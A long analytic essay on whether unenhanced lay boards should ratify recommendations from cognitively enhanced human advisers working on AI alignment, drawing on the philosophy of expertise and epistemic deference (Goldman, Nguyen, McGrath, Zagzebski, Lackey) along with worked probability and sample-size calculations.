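# Deferring to advisers who judge better, and what lay ratification adds

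## Enhanced advisers, lay deciders and the case against ratification

Human intelligence amplification means raising people's cognitive ability above today's range, for example by selecting or editing embryos or by connecting brains to computers. Nobody can yet do it to any large degree. Some supporters want it mainly to help with AI alignment, the problem of getting very capable AI systems to pursue what people want them to. They suspect that no researcher now alive can solve this problem, and they hope that smarter ones could.

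If enhanced people existed, everyone else would have to decide how much to leave to them. One compromise is to have the enhanced people recommend and the unenhanced people vote, so that nothing takes effect without ordinary human consent. But the reason for consulting the advisers is that they judge better than the voters. If they do, the vote seems to add nothing when the voters agree with the advice and to do damage when they don't.

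### Why some people want enhanced advisers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, uses the phrase "enhanced human labor" for human work of significantly higher quality than any now available. The routes he lists are whole brain emulation (copying the working structure of a brain into software), biological interventions, and external tools such as brain-computer interfaces. In his account, this labor differs from the labor of future AI systems because it inherits human motivations by default.

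Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue for the biological route in the online resources to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that alignment does not look fundamentally unsolvable, but that human researchers are not at a level where believing they have a solution is good evidence that they have one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to the alchemists, who reliably fooled themselves into thinking they could turn lead into gold, even though knowing how ought to feel different from merely being convinced that one knows. People usually survive this sort of mistake and eventually correct it through experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligent machine built on a mistaken theory would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the result.

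Yudkowsky and Soares, then, largely want enhancement to improve self-knowledge. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalizing, and might reach the point where an idea they expect to work does work. The two still expect such people to make plenty of mistakes, and hope only that they would no longer be systematically overconfident.

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI and, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough for the problem. His blog post *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) argues more generally that extra brainpower should help good projects more than bad ones. Good outcomes are narrow targets, so achieving one takes more understanding than causing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, for example,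 but helping one requires knowing where and how to cut. Someone who wants large effects of any kind can also try repeatedly, whereas some of the most important good outcomes allow only one attempt, which people must get right by thinking. He argues from plausibility, without measurements, and grants that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs.

None of these people expects enhanced researchers to win a race. Yudkowsky and Soares want the AI companies shut down first, and then want many enhanced researchers to work for years or decades. Even on an optimistic view, the wait would be long. A commenter on *New cause area*, an Effective Altruism Forum post in favor of amplification, pointed out that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years.

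### Whether the advisers would want what other people want

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that augmented humans pose no major "human alignment" problem because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, also on the If Anyone Builds It site, adds that people can usually follow one another's reasoning and seem to have some chance of telling who is actually kind from who is somewhat sociopathic. *Biological superintelligence*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, makes the boldest version of the claim, that biological superintelligence would solve the alignment problem by avoiding it entirely.

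Yudkowsky and Soares concede that any group of people has incentive problems, and that these matter far more in a group whose task is to create superintelligence. They expect the problems to be tractable if the people start out visibly altruistic and charitable, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. They also call it entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab.

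The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, thinks this gets the comparison backwards. Misaligned drives are a possibility in AI but a known fact in humans. People want status, power and self-preservation, some of them scheme and betray, and wealth or power tends to corrupt them over time. Developers can read much of an AI system's reasoning, pause the system, restore an earlier version and copy a good one, but nobody can do any of this with a person. Each enhanced individual would be a separate alignment problem, and an experiment on how genes affect character would take about twenty years to produce results. Millidge also asks what anyone would do on discovering that a tenth of a cohort were brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over, and he sees no answer that isn't dystopian.

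Other critics worry about change over time. A commenter on a LessWrong post also titled *Biological superintelligence* argued that enhancement replaces the usual alignment problem with the problem of preserving a person's values and character through an upheaval that could exceed any psychedelic experience. In the discussion of *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non-AI agents?*, one participant took the adage that power corrupts to mean that people commonly seem trustworthy, even to themselves, until they have power to abuse, but noted that the adage's existence doesn't make it universally true. Benson-Tilsen himself allows that a small minority with sole access to an empowering technology might start to deviate morally. He proposes making the technology widely available, but that would not help in the early years, when the few enhanced people are all advisers.

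The two sides are partly picturing different things. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a modestly enhanced team, while Millidge imagines a successor population with IQs perhaps in the 300s, which he reckons could grow by about ten million a year if society spent on it what it now spends on data centers. His argument that biology gives us less control than software seems strong at either scale, but it concerns which path is safer overall. A lay board would face the narrower question of whether its advisers' aims might differ from the public's by enough to need checking. The proponents have already conceded a good deal on that question, since their three conditions would be unnecessary if having a human brain were guarantee enough.

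### Recommending and voting

Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a well-designed institution but leave the design open. A lay vote is one natural option, though they do not propose it. Suppose a board of twelve unenhanced people receives a plan for building an AI system, along with three hundred pages of reasoning, of which they can follow perhaps forty. The advisers who wrote the plan cannot carry it out until the board approves it.

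An *enhanced adviser*, in this arrangement, is a person with cognitive ability raised well above the normal range who recommends but does not decide. A *lay reviewer* is anyone who judges a recommendation without the adviser's ability in that domain. Even a professor of computer science on the board is a lay reviewer if the advisers outclass her in the matter at hand. *Ratification* is the requirement that lay reviewers approve a recommendation before it takes effect. It gives them a *veto*, the power to reject a recommendation but not to replace it, so after a rejection things stay as they are until the advisers propose something else. *Deference* means adopting the adviser's judgment because it is the adviser's. A board member who works through the argument and finds it convincing agrees rather than defers. On the other two hundred and sixty pages, she has little choice but to defer or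 to object without understanding the argument.

A recommendation can be bad in two ways that matter here. The first is a *gross error*, a recommendation that is badly wrong by the adviser's own aims. For example, an adviser might specify that a system shut down when a reading passes a limit, but confuse two units and set the limit a thousand times too high. The adviser would withdraw the plan at once if shown the mistake.

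In *value divergence*, by contrast, the recommendation serves the adviser's aims but not those of the people it is meant for. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong post about keeping enhanced people's values stable, suggested that kindness without a specific commitment to people who already exist could develop into a form of utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total welfare. The commenter argued that nearly every form of that view would endorse using the matter and energy of existing people for something else. The post's author replied that a being that grew out of kindness would probably not kill anyone for such a purpose. In a milder and more plausible case, an adviser might recommend a plan that puts everyone now living at considerable risk for the sake of a vastly larger future population. Pointing out the risk would not make the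 adviser withdraw the plan, because the adviser had already considered it and thought it worth taking.

### The argument against the vote

The case against ratification runs as follows.

1. The adviser is right more often than the reviewers.
2. A reviewer who agrees with the adviser changes nothing, because the recommendation would have taken effect without the vote.
3. A reviewer who disagrees with the adviser is probably wrong.
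4. The vote is therefore idle when it approves and harmful when it rejects, unless it catches gross error or value divergence.

Premise 3 follows from premise 1 if the adviser and the reviewer make their mistakes independently. If the adviser is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and the reviewer on 70 percent, they disagree on about 34 questions in every hundred. The adviser is right on 27 of those and the reviewer on 7, so a dissenting reviewer is wrong roughly four times in five. If the adviser is right 99 percent of the time, the dissenter is wrong in about 98 percent of disagreements. These are averages over every kind of disagreement, though, and a reviewer who has spotted a confusion of units may be much more likely to be right than one who dislikes a conclusion. The exception in step 4 depends on that possibility.

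The argument for enhancement also lends premise 3 some support. If today's best researchers cannot tell whether their own alignment plans are sound, a board of ordinary people presumably can't either, so the board's sense that a plan looks wrong would be little evidence against it.

A thought experiment by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer shows what the harm might look like. In it, ants have aligned humans to purposes ants understand, such as building bridges and defense, which keeps the humans from investigating the world scientifically. Conitzer is discussing AI aligned to human concepts, but a board that rejected whatever it could not follow would treat its advisers in much the same way, and it could not know what it had lost.

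A board testing the argument has to check each premise separately. For premise 1, it has to establish that the advisers judge better and on which questions, since skill at designing AI systems may not carry over to deciding which risks people should run. Premise 2 is nearly a truism for a single recommendation that has already been made. It could still fail if advisers write different recommendations when they expect a vote, or if approval matters for reasons other than better decisions, such as legitimacy.

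Premise 3 raises a philosophical question about how much of their own judgment reviewers should set aside. On one view, called preemption, the adviser's judgment replaces the reviewer's own reasons altogether. The premise also requires a calculation, because "probably wrong" leaves out the stakes. The board has to compare what it gains by blocking a bad plan with what it loses by blocking good ones. The exception in step 4 depends on evidence about how often lay reviewers catch gross errors, how much they can detect of divergent values, and whether training or better procedures would improve either.

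### What stands in for the missing evidence

All of that evidence comes from proxies, because there are no enhanced advisers to study. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, that augmentation technology is still in its infancy. Millidge notes that biologists have made eggs and sperm from other cells in mice but not yet in humans. That is only one of several steps his version of enhancement would need.

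The two main substitutes are human experts advising laypeople, and people reviewing the output of algorithms or AI systems more accurate than they are. Both resemble the real case in the ways that matter to a board, because one party judges better and the other has the final say but cannot simply redo the better judge's work. Researchers can also often find out afterwards who was right.

Unlike the algorithms, an enhanced adviser can argue back. A doctor who overrides a risk score meets no resistance from it, but a board member who objects to an enhanced adviser will get an answer, very likely an impressive one, whether or not the objection was sound. Such answers might settle mistaken objections sooner, or they might persuade reviewers to drop correct ones. Studies of algorithms that don't argue can't show which, though studies of AI systems that explain themselves come somewhat closer.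 A scoring formula also has no goals of its own, so people's experience of overriding one tells us far more about catching gross errors than about catching value divergence.

Human experts argue and have interests, but they exceed laypeople mainly by training. A juror could in principle have studied engineering, and a second engineer can check the first. No course of study would bring a board member up to an enhanced adviser's level, and only other enhanced people, who might share the advisers' blind spots, could check their work in full. Studies of experts and laypeople therefore probably overstate how well lay reviewers would do with enhanced advisers, though nobody can say by how much.

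Studying the brightest people now living does not solve this problem. Millidge points out that any study, however large, includes only a few people far out in the tail of the distribution, and the people he has in mind would lie further out than anyone in the data. He is discussing how to predict the effects of a set of genes on a person's abilities and character, but his point applies equally to predicting how such a person would behave as an adviser.

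## Establishing that the adviser judges better, and about what

The case against the vote starts from the premise that the adviser is right more often than the reviewers. A board can't accept this just because the advisers, or whoever enhanced them, say so. It needs evidence that its own members can assess, and that evidence must be about the questions the advisers will advise on.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone with an extensive stock of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply it to new questions there. He requires experts to do better than the vast majority of people and also to meet a minimum standard that doesn't depend on how anyone else performs. Someone who avoids a few popular mistakes in a field where nearly everybody is wrong is not an expert. The best of the alchemists whom Yudkowsky and Soares mention presumably knew more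 than his rivals, but he still couldn't make gold. A board could therefore have excellent evidence that its advisers do better than everyone else without having any evidence that their plans will work.

### What a layperson can go on

A layperson can try to settle an expert's claim herself or try to assess the expert. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls the first approach extremely unpromising, because training gives experts a significant edge. Goldman takes the second approach and asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

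Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice deciding which expert judges better. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true, and she may also be unable to judge how well they support the conclusion. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, that is some evidence of greater expertise, though Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression. The warning applies especially to enhanced advisers, who could probably out-argue an unenhanced critic whether or not they were right.

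A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. Suppose a board thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each adviser endorses 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones. One endorsement raises the odds that the claim is true to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent. A second endorsement, from an adviser who reached her view independently, raises them to 81 to 1, or almost 99 percent. If she always follows the first adviser, however, she would have endorsed the claim whether he was right or wrong, and the odds stay at 9 to 1. Goldman shows that the odds also stay at 9 to 1 if she follows him only some of the time, provided she is just as likely to follow him when he is wrong as when he is right. If she would reject half of his mistaken endorsements and none of his correct ones, the odds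 rise to 18 to 1.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea. But he argues that an opinion that depends on another can still add something, because the follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow. Even so, a board would struggle to see its advisers as very independent if they had grown up in one program, with similar enhancements and the same teachers.

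Credentials raise the same difficulty, since Goldman treats them as an indirect form of agreement, in which examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. He also distinguishes a field's primary questions, which its researchers want answered, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. Someone can know the secondary material thoroughly and still be largely wrong on the primary questions. Enhanced advisers would presumably do brilliantly in any examination on the literature, but that wouldn't show whether they could solve problems that remain open in it.

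Laypeople can often discover an adviser's interests more easily than the adviser's ability. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A conflict of interest gives a board reason to trust an adviser less, but the lack of one doesn't show that the adviser is able.

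### Why the track record carries most weight

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. To use it, the novice has to know which of the expert's past answers were right. Goldman argues that she can sometimes check this without being an expert, because a question can be out of a layperson's reach at one time and within it later. In 2001, hardly anyone could work out whether a solar eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. If an astronomer repeatedly gets such questions right, laypeople can verify, without learning any astronomy, that she has some way of knowing the answers that other people don't have.

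A track record also supports the other sources of evidence. A second expert's endorsement is weak evidence until somebody has reason to trust that expert. Goldman points out that once novices have verified a few experts directly, they can reasonably draw inferences about the people those experts train or recommend.

He concedes that novices often cannot obtain track records. A juror, for instance, has no chance to investigate the witnesses. A standing board can do better because it can start collecting a record years before it relies on it. It should write down each question and what will count as a correct answer before the adviser responds, and it should count every question asked, including those the adviser later calls unfair. Reviewers should answer the same questions, since a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. A forecaster in a desert can be right 95 percent of the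 time by always predicting a dry day.

Where advisers give probabilities, the board can use the Brier score, which forecasters first used for weather. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average squared difference between the adviser's probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. An adviser who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

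The score also rewards honesty. If an adviser believes the probability is q but states r, she expects a score of q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r². The derivative with respect to r is 2(r − q), so the expected score is lowest when r equals q. An adviser who cares only about her score therefore does best by stating what she believes.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose the board wants to show that an adviser is right 90 percent of the time rather than 80 percent. It will tolerate a 5 percent chance of passing an adviser who is really at 80 percent, and it wants an 80 percent chance of passing one who is really at 90. Under the usual normal approximation, the number of questions needed is

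n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 83.

The two square roots measure how much chance can affect the result on a single question at each level of ability. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations corresponding to the 5 percent and 80 percent requirements. The board would ask 83 questions and pass an adviser who got at least 73 right. An adviser who is right 80 percent of the time would pass about 4 times in 100, and one who is right 90 percent of the time would pass about 80 times in 100.

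A wider gap takes fewer questions to detect, and about 26 are enough to separate 90 percent from 70 percent. If the board also has to measure its own success rate, separating 90 percent from 80 percent takes about 157 questions for the adviser and another 157 for the reviewers, when they answer separate sets. Any of these tests is feasible. At one resolved question a week, 83 questions take about nineteen months.

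Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. Suppose that each of an adviser's recommendations has a probability q of being disastrous, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no disasters in n cases is then (1 − q)ⁿ. A board that wants 95 percent confidence can rule out only values of q for which this chance is below 5 percent. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n when q is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean record of n cases therefore shows only that the disaster rate is probably below about 3/n.

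To show that disasters are rarer than 1 in 1,000, then, the board needs about 3,000 cases without a disaster, which at one a week would take almost 58 years. An adviser who answered all 83 questions in the earlier test correctly could still have a disaster rate of about 3.5 percent, or one in 28. Even an adviser whose true rate was 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would have only about a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a disaster. If one disaster did occur, the board would need about 4,700 cases in total, with no second disaster, to claim the same bound.

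Average scores do little to reveal rare catastrophic mistakes. The worst possible Brier score on one question is 1, so one such mistake in a thousand answers adds at most 0.001 to the average. An adviser could be far better than the board by any ordinary measure and still make an intolerable mistake once in every few hundred recommendations.

Pooling advisers would build up cases faster, since thirty advisers with a hundred clean cases each also make 3,000, but it bounds only the group's average rate, which could hide one reckless adviser. If all thirty share a blind spot that only an unusual situation exposes, their cases are also far less independent than the calculation requires. Simulations would produce cases even faster, but only for the kinds of disaster that somebody thought to simulate. A case counts as clean only if a disaster would have become visible by the time the board scored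 it. Nobody can accumulate thousands of trials in situations where, as Benson-Tilsen pointed out, people get only one attempt.

### Questions without an answer key

All of this depends on questions whose answers laypeople can eventually see. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, studies domains where that doesn't happen. He calls a domain obvious if ordinary adults can recognize success in it. Axe-throwing is obvious because a layperson can test an expert by handing her an axe and pointing at a target. Aeronautical engineering is obvious too, at least for the profession as a whole. A layperson can't follow the engineers' reasoning, but she can see that planes rarely crash, which gives her reason to trust the profession's own licenses and reviews.

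A subtle domain has no such test. Nguyen says he cannot tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. Laypeople may still be able to check a subtle domain through an obvious one that depends on it. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see whether a reactor works, so a working reactor is indirect evidence for the physics. A *cognitive island* is a subtle domain that is also isolated, with no link to a field that laypeople can test. On an island, only experts can recognize other experts. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands, and that philosophy may be one too.

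Some philosophers have concluded that advice on an island is useless, because novices can't find the experts and the experts don't need advice. Nguyen replies that most people who seek advice are neither complete novices nor perfect experts, and that they can recognize someone better than themselves. In one of his cases, an academic adviser keeps producing arguments that the student finds, on reflection, better than his own. In another, a friend explains the student's intuitions more clearly than he can. The student uses his own judgment in both cases, but he has grounds to rate the other person's more highly.

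The danger is that people with bad judgment use the same method. Someone with badly mistaken moral views will find the wrong people insightful, and their advice will confirm and deepen those mistakes. Nguyen calls the result a *runaway echo chamber* and stresses that it can arise without laziness or malice. In fields where expertise can be tested independently, a failed repair or a crashed plane would eventually interrupt the process.

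A board faces another difficulty, because its members have to certify the advisers together. Nguyen distinguishes a person's private grounds for trusting an expert from what he calls a public license, a method of evaluating experts that people on different sides of a dispute can all accept. He thinks islands allow private grounds, but don't allow a public license as long as people disagree substantially. If the twelve members of a board hold different moral views, they will tend to rank moral advisers differently, even if each reasons well from their own views.

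### Moral judgment

The philosopher Sarah McGrath has made the related argument about morality in most detail. She believes that moral questions have correct answers and that some people may well be better at finding them, but she sees a difficulty in identifying those people. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, quotes her as saying that we have no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who is getting moral questions right. McGrath adds that philosophers have studied these questions for a long time without reaching agreement.

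In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, McGrath contrasts moral experts with weather apps and cobblers. Anyone can check the app by stepping outside to see whether it is raining, or check the cobbler's work by wearing the shoes to see whether they last. But when a utilitarian such as Peter Singer and a follower of Kant such as Christine Korsgaard give opposite answers, a layperson can choose between them only by using her own moral judgment, which is part of what she hoped to improve on.

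Raising an adviser's intelligence doesn't obviously help establish that they judge moral questions better. Singer has proposed that moral experts reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, know the relevant facts and have time to think. Enhanced advisers could satisfy all five conditions better than anyone now alive. McGrath objects that philosophy professors already satisfy them to a high degree and still disagree about all kinds of moral questions, so some of them must be wrong. Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory, in which case people with different theories would look for different experts.

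McGrath calls the difference between morality and other subjects one of degree. If a society is full of unrest, for example, that is some evidence that it is unjust. She also describes a kind of moral track record. Suppose two people have often disagreed, and one of them has usually come to accept the other's view after further reflection, experience or discussion. The one who changed her mind then has some reason to think the other is more likely to be right about their present disagreements.

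With an enhanced adviser, this record would be hard to interpret, since people might come to agree with her because she was persuasive. A board could seal her opinions, think for a few years without her, and then check whether its own views had moved toward hers. That would remove the persuasion, but a move toward her views might still mean only that she was good at predicting how people's opinions change.

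Sherman argues that people can sometimes identify the less reliable side of a moral dispute without an independent check. Money distorts judgment on factual questions, so it probably distorts moral judgment too. McGrath accepts a version of this point, agreeing that opponents of slavery had good reason to think that financial interests in the slave trade skewed the judgment of those who defended slavery. Evidence of this kind can count against an adviser, but it can't establish that an adviser with no such interest judges well.

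A board can separate the moral part of a recommendation from the rest. McGrath distinguishes pure moral deference, in which one person trusts another's moral judgment, from the impure kind, in which the other person merely knows more of the facts. Suppose an adviser recommends a plan that she thinks has a 1 percent chance of killing a thousand people. The 1 percent is a factual estimate, and she may have an excellent record with estimates. But whether the plan's benefits justify that risk is partly a moral question, and her record doesn't show that she judges moral questions well.

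### Whether success carries over

A defender of the advisers might reply that the board is asking for too much. If the advisers do far better than everyone else wherever anyone can check, it would be odd if their advantage ended exactly where checking becomes impossible. Nguyen relies on a similar inference. In one of his cases, a man who knows he is poor at noticing racial insensitivity asks a friend about a Halloween costume. He cannot check the friend's judgment on that subject, but he takes the advice because he has found the friend's judgment sound on other moral matters. Nguyen notes that this inference assumes the different parts of morality are connected.

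For people who want enhanced advisers, the most important example is research taste, the ability to tell which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in. Success on checkable questions is good evidence of research taste only if both depend heavily on the same ability. An adviser might forecast experiments well because she knows thousands of earlier ones, which would help her less in choosing a direction that nobody had tried. The checkable questions also have to be reasonably similar to the uncheckable ones. They usually differ in at least one way, because the adviser has found out when she was wrong about the checkable ones and has been able to correct herself. Finally, she has to be as careful and candid when nobody can score her as when somebody can.

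A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of the correlation between ability on checkable questions and ability on uncheckable ones. Suppose both abilities follow a bell curve across the population, and an adviser is three standard deviations above average on the checkable questions, or about the top one in 700. If the correlation is 0.7, her expected ability on the uncheckable questions is 2.1 standard deviations above average, and she has only about a 1 in 600 chance of being worse than average at them. If the correlation is 0.3, her expected ability is 0.9 standard deviations above average, and that chance rises to about 17 percent. Nobody knows the right figure for enhanced advisers, and a correlation measured in ordinary people might not hold so far out in the tail, as Millidge warns about predictions of this kind.

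For research taste, a board could begin to measure the connection. Lines of research eventually succeed or fail, and some lead to machines and medicines that laypeople can see working, so the domain isn't a true island. The board could ask advisers to rank research proposals now and score the rankings in ten years. Better still, it could check whether past researchers who forecast individual results well also chose better directions. The evidence would be thin, because a researcher might choose ten major directions in a career, far short of 83, and nobody usually finds out what the rejected ones would have produced. But even modest evidence could make the transfer of trust more reasonable or less so.

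The same study isn't available for the question of which risks people should run. To find out whether good forecasters also judge that question well, researchers would first have to agree on a list of correct answers to score them against.

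## Deciding how much of one's own judgment to set aside

Suppose a board has tested its adviser and found good evidence that the adviser judges better than any member about, for example, how AI systems will behave. A member will still have her own opinions, and some will conflict with the adviser's. On the preemption view, the adviser's judgment replaces her reasons. On the *total-evidence view*, it is one piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, which she weighs with everything else she knows.

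### Letting the adviser's judgment replace one's own

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave the best-known defense of preemption in her 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*. Anne Baril's review, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, traces the argument back to people's trust in their own minds. The argument, which includes a step Zagzebski adapts from Joseph Raz's account of political authority, runs as follows.

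1. Everyone has to trust their own faculties, because nobody can check them without using them.
2. Other people have similar faculties, so anyone who trusts her own is committed to giving theirs some trust too.
3. On some subjects, she can conscientiously judge that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what a particular person believes than by working the matter out herself.
4. If she only adds that person's belief to her own reasons, her own reasons will sometimes win, and she will be right less often than if she had always followed.
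5. That person's belief should therefore replace her own reasons on the matter.

Baril doubts step 2. Zagzebski thinks self-trust is rational because it relieves inner conflict, and Baril compares this to trusting yourself because someone will give you a cupcake if you do. The cupcake would give you no reason to trust anyone else, even someone whose faculties are similar to yours. A board that has tested its adviser doesn't need step 2, because it has direct evidence that she is reliable.

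Step 4 matters most. In the earlier example, the 90 percent adviser and the independent 70 percent reviewer disagree on 34 of every hundred questions, and the adviser is right on 27 of those. Suppose the reviewer sides with herself in half of the disagreements but can't tell which half to choose. Compared with always deferring, she gains 3.5 correct answers on average and loses 13.5, so she scores 80 percent and could reach 90 only by deferring every time.

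Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but thinks this argument fails to establish it. In one of his examples, ignorant Al knows that sophomore Sue is very likely to be wrong, though slightly less likely than he is. Following Sue is the best Al can do, but that doesn't justify him in believing her.

Keren also points out that step 4 leaves out the option of suspending judgment, which is open to someone deciding what to believe but not to someone who must either sell shares or keep them. In the example above, the adviser and the reviewer agree on 66 questions and are both wrong on only 3 of them. A reviewer who believes only what they both believe therefore makes 3 mistakes per hundred questions, compared with the adviser's 10. However, she has no opinion on the other 34 questions, including 27 that the adviser gets right. Whether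 this is better than always believing the adviser depends on how much worse it is to be wrong than to have no answer.

### Weighing everything

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey defends the total-evidence view in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. She thinks people should treat every expert roughly as jurors treat an expert witness. Jurors may give the testimony great weight, but there would be little point in having a jury if the testimony alone settled the matter.

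Lackey has several objections to step 4. Zagzebski supports it with experiments in which a green light flashes 75 percent of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75 percent of the time. People guess green about 75 percent of the time, so they are right only about 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Lackey replies that people could match the rats without discarding any reasons, just by giving the better source enough weight to always outweigh everything else.

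Augusto Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, argues that a reviewer can give their own reasons some weight and still defer to an adviser on yes-or-no beliefs, but not on degrees of confidence. If the adviser is 90 percent confident, giving the reviewer's own reasons any weight will move the reviewer at least slightly away from 90. Someone who thinks the adviser's figure is the most accurate available should not want to move.

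Lackey also proposes a policy that she thinks would do better than always following the adviser. The reviewer follows the adviser except when she is certain, or knows, that the adviser is wrong. If the reviewer in the example sides with herself in only 10 of the 34 disagreements and is right in 6 of those, she scores 92 percent and beats the adviser. Hexsel objects that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, and that their certainty often comes from not knowing the subject. The policy beats always following only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules the adviser. Whether reviewers are right that often is an empirical question that philosophical argument can't settle.

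Lackey also worries about what happens when trust ends. A person who has relied on an authority for years has had no reason to collect evidence, listen to critics or think the subject through. If she discovers that the authority is unreliable, she has nothing to fall back on. Board members who had stopped forming their own views would be in the same position if their advisers proved unreliable, which is when they would most need those views.

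### The predatory expert

Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* added an objection that she considers wholly new. A predatory expert uses his standing to harm the people who rely on him. Hexsel describes one of her examples, an American gynecologist who used his medical expertise to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. When a patient objects, such a doctor assures her that the procedure is standard. That question falls within his field, so preemption seems to require the patient to set aside her own evidence and believe him.

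Hexsel replies that under preemption a layperson should adopt what the expert believes, and this doctor does not believe what he says. By the time he reassures the patient, his behavior has given her good reason to doubt his sincerity, so she is free to use everything she knows.

The reply seems right, but it makes preemption depend on a judgment about honesty, which the layperson has to make without the expert's help. A record of accurate forecasts shows that an adviser can find the truth, but it is weaker evidence that she will report it when she has something to gain by lying. Reviewers who worry about value divergence can therefore keep using evidence about the adviser's motives on either view. But the best evidence of a lie is often that the claim is false, which they are poorly placed to judge.

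### Shared beliefs and lost understanding

Preemption also has odd results when the layperson and the expert agree, a problem Christoph Jäger raised in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). Suppose a reviewer believes, for good reasons, that a plan will work, and then learns that the adviser agrees. Under preemption, she should stop basing her belief on those reasons and rest it entirely on the adviser's opinion.

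Replacing one's own reasons with an adviser's judgment can throw away evidence. When the 90 percent adviser and the 70 percent reviewer agree, they are right on 63 questions out of 66, or about 95 percent. A reviewer who also counts her own reasons can be that confident, rather than only 90 percent confident. In *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, Jäger (2022) reports that the philosopher Katherine Dormandy makes the same point in terms of probability.

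Preemptionists answer that the adviser has probably considered the reviewer's reasons already, so adding them again would count them twice. That is a good answer if the adviser has in fact considered them. The 95 percent figure depends on the two judgments being independent, and it falls toward 90 as the adviser's opinion takes in more of what the reviewer noticed. Jäger doubts that an expert will always have considered everything a layperson knows. He also thinks that when you learn an expert holds a belief partly for the same reason you do, you learn something new about how good that reason is.

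His other objection is that a student who replaces all of her reasons for a claim with the fact that her teacher believes it has a true belief but little understanding. By understanding he means a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together, including which reasons count for and against a claim. Jäger contrasts this kind of deference with learning from what he calls a Socratic authority, who helps people see where their own reasons belong and where they went wrong. A board would get more from such an adviser, because members who understand part of one plan are better prepared to question the next. Grundmann, a preemptionist, replies that a layperson can defer first and gain understanding afterward. She accepts the expert's conclusion, then practices reasoning toward it, and can rely on her own understanding once her answers regularly match the expert's.

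### When the expert says something absurd

Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. If the doctor's judgment replaces all of the patient's reasons, the patient seems to have no reason left to reject the advice. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because she trusts her belief about the pills more than her belief about the doctor. Lackey objects that comparing the two beliefs is just weighing evidence.

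Thomas Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends preemption but agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails. Suppose some widgets look red, and a reliable colleague then explains that they are under a red light. Their appearance is no longer evidence about their color, however vividly red they look, so it can't be evidence that the colleague was wrong about the light. By the same reasoning, a preempted reason can't help overturn the authority that preempted it.

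Grundmann offers a narrower version of preemption. An expert has normally considered whatever evidence the layperson has in the field and has weighed it better. If the layperson counts that evidence again, she will move away from the expert's judgment, most likely for the worse. His version applies only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence allows several equally rational answers.

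On this version, the expert's judgment replaces the layperson's reasons only within the expert's field. She can still use logic, knowledge from other fields, and information about what other experts think. In one of Grundmann's cases, five friends share a bill of €242, and Paul does the sum in his head and announces that each of them owes €450. The others can reject this without trusting their own arithmetic over his, because a share cannot be larger than the whole. The patient can reject the 4,000 pills because she would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them.

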